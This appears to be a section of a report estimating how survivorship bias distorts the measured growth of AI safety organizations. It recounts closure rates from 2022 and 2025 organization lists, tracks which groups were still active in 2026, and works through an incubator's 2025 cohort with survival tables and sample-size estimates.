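### The same correction for AI safety

The 277 organization-years contain the same error. MIRI contributes 24 of them, starting in 2000, but McAleese did not list it until 2022. A similar institute that opened in 2000 and closed in 2010 would have had little chance of appearing on his list, so the calculation would omit its closure while counting all of MIRI's years of survival.

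The correction is to count each organization only from the date of the first list that named it. For the 21 technical groups in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, that date is September 2022, and the 2025 table provides a check three years later. The 49 groups that McAleese added in 2025 contribute no data yet, because nobody has followed up on them.

| Closures counted | Closures | Organization-years | Closure rate |
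|---|---|---|---|
| As published, counting from founding | 3 | 277 | 1.1% |
| As published, counting from the 2022 list | 3 | 57 | 5.3% |
| Only the Future of Humanity Institute, from the 2022 list | 1 | 59 | 1.7% |
| The institute and Encultured AI, from the 2022 list | 2 | About 60 | 3.3% |

The first two rows use the same three closures, so the correction alone multiplies the rate by almost five. But two of those closures were not real, so 5.3 percent is too high. The last row assumes that Encultured AI, the startup that disappeared from the lists, closed about halfway through the three years.

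The best estimate of the closure rate seems to be between 1.7 and 3.3 percent for groups well known enough to be on a list in 2022. If organizations missing from the 2025 table closed at the same rate, the technical field actually grew about 20 to 22 percent a year instead of 24. Groups that never reached a list probably closed at a higher rate, which would lower the growth rate further.

### Following the 2022 list

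Researchers can repair part of a growth curve by taking an old list of organizations as it stood and checking what happened to each one. Adding groups discovered later would bring back survivorship bias, since those groups had to survive long enough to be discovered.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), a think tank, repeated its 2017 survey of a neighboring field, projects trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The new survey added searches of GitHub and the company database Crunchbase, and it found many more projects. The two totals alone would suggest rapid growth, but after allowing for the wider search, the institute concluded that the field had changed little in three years, with some of the 2017 projects now inactive and some new ones in their place.

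For the 2022 technical list, the check found one closure, the Future of Humanity Institute, and one group whose status is unknown, Encultured AI. The other 19 groups all show some sign of activity from 2025 or later. Sixteen had live entries on the AISafety.com map in March 2026, and the 2025 table lists the other three as active: GoodAI, Jacob Steinhardt's group and Vincent Conitzer's group.

A live entry on the map does not prove that an organization is still active, since the map still had one for Ought. There is better evidence for some groups. New York University's Alignment Research Group was part of an announcement in July 2026, and *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* gives counts of Apart's fellows and hackathons up to November 2025.

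All 12 organizations on the 2022 non-technical list were also on the map in March 2026. One of them, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving, so searching only for the old name could have made it look closed. DeepMind and OpenAI were on both 2022 lists, so the two lists together contain 31 different organizations. The table shows how many were still active three years later, first if the organization whose status is unknown closed and then if it survived.

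| 2022 list | Named | Active | Closed | Unknown | Three-year survival | Closures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 21 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 90–95% | 1.6–3.3% |
| Non-technical | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Both, without duplicates | 31 | 29 | 1 | 1 | 94–97% | 1.1–2.2% |

At the closure rates for social service organizations, about three to five of the 31 organizations would have closed in three years. The observed count of one or two is somewhat low but not remarkable. The evidence for unusual durability is therefore much weaker here than in the full technical table, which had three closures when about 11 were expected.

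McAleese's list lacked about half of the technical groups now dated to 2022 or earlier. The groups it included were probably better known and better funded than those it left out, so they could be expected to last somewhat longer.

The follow-up also changes the growth curve. Adding Encultured AI raises the 2022 stock from 39 to 40 organizations and lowers average annual growth between 2022 and 2025 from 19 to 18 percent. Restoring MIRI and the New York University group raises the 2025 stock from 66 to 68 and brings growth back to 19 percent. The errors happen to cancel, but each changes annual growth by about a percentage point, even though it involves only one or two organizations.

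### The Catalyze cohort

The best list for measuring early failure would name organizations before anyone knew whether they would succeed. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people start AI safety organizations, published a list close to this in early 2025, introducing the 11 organizations from its first incubation program. They included TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware, and AI Leadership Collective, which planned fellowships for employees of AI companies.

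These were early-stage organizations. Three described themselves as "most likely" nonprofit, so a researcher using legal registers might not have found them. Lyra Research was asking for $100,000 for six months of work. Only one of the 11, Luthien, is in the 2025 tables, which McAleese compiled about half a year later. A few of the others may fall outside his definition of AI safety. Netholabs, for example, works on emulating brains.

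The next table shows each group's latest sign of activity, taken from the 2025 tables, the March 2026 map and the other sources.

| Organization | Latest sign of activity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Luthien | Changing its legal form in 2026 | Active |
| TamperSec | Named as a new AI security startup in November 2025 | Active at that time |
| Lyra Research and an unnamed company in "stealth" | The map lists Coordinal Research, which does similar work | Possibly renamed or merged |
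| Wiser Human, Netholabs, More Light, Live Theory, Anchor Research, Aintelope and AI Leadership Collective | None in these sources | Unknown |

Lyra and the unnamed company both planned to automate AI safety research, and Coordinal builds systems for that purpose. A name search cannot show whether Coordinal replaced one of them, both or neither. If Lyra and the unnamed company merged, the number of independent teams fell by one even though everyone kept working.

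Survival in this cohort is therefore between 2 of 11 (18 percent) and 11 of 11. That range is too wide to be useful, but silence is too weak a sign of closure to count the seven unknown organizations as closed. Writing to the founders to ask when they last had someone working on the project could narrow the range.

Catalyze's own measures of success would only partly help identify closures. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* includes a target for at least 30 percent of incubated organizations to each raise more than $1 million within a year, which means four in a cohort of 11. An organization could raise less than that and still be active, and most of these 11 were looking for less than $1 million.

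The cohort matters because estimates for very young organizations differ widely. At the first-year rate for social service organizations, fewer than one of the 11 would have closed within a year. In Yang and Aldrich's 2017 study, which used the same panel of American businesses, 3.1 percent of ventures failed each month at the start and about half that by the 40th month. At those rates, about three of the 11 would have closed in their first year. Three is probably too many, because the AI safety groups had mentors and in some cases seed funding, while more than half of the businesses had a single owner.

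If three organizations did close, the published curve would show neither their foundings nor their closures. Omitting the same share of short-lived groups from every cohort would make the totals too low without affecting the growth rate. But lists are more likely to include short-lived groups from the past year or two, because some of them are still active. Recent cohorts therefore look larger than older ones, even if the same number of groups started each year.

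### How many organizations a follow-up needs

One closure in 59 organization-years is very little evidence. The 95 percent range for the underlying closure rate runs from almost zero to about 9 percent a year. Correcting the measured 24 percent growth for closures at those rates would put true growth anywhere from 12 to 24 percent. The estimated closure rate is 1.7 or 3.3 percent depending on whether one video game startup closed, and both figures are well within the range for that rate.

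Longer lists of organizations would improve estimates of the closure rate more than better statistics would. The 2025 tables contain 106 different active organizations. A check of all 106 in September 2027, two years after McAleese published the tables, would find about 2 closures if the rate were 1 percent a year and about 10 if it were 5 percent. Ten closures would give a range of roughly 2 to 9 percent a year, which would rule out the 1.1 percent in the published table but would not distinguish 3 percent from 5 percent.

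Old copies of the AISafety.com map would add more names of organizations. The graveyard for discontinued projects in *Map of AI Safety v2* could supply some closures, but each would still need a date.
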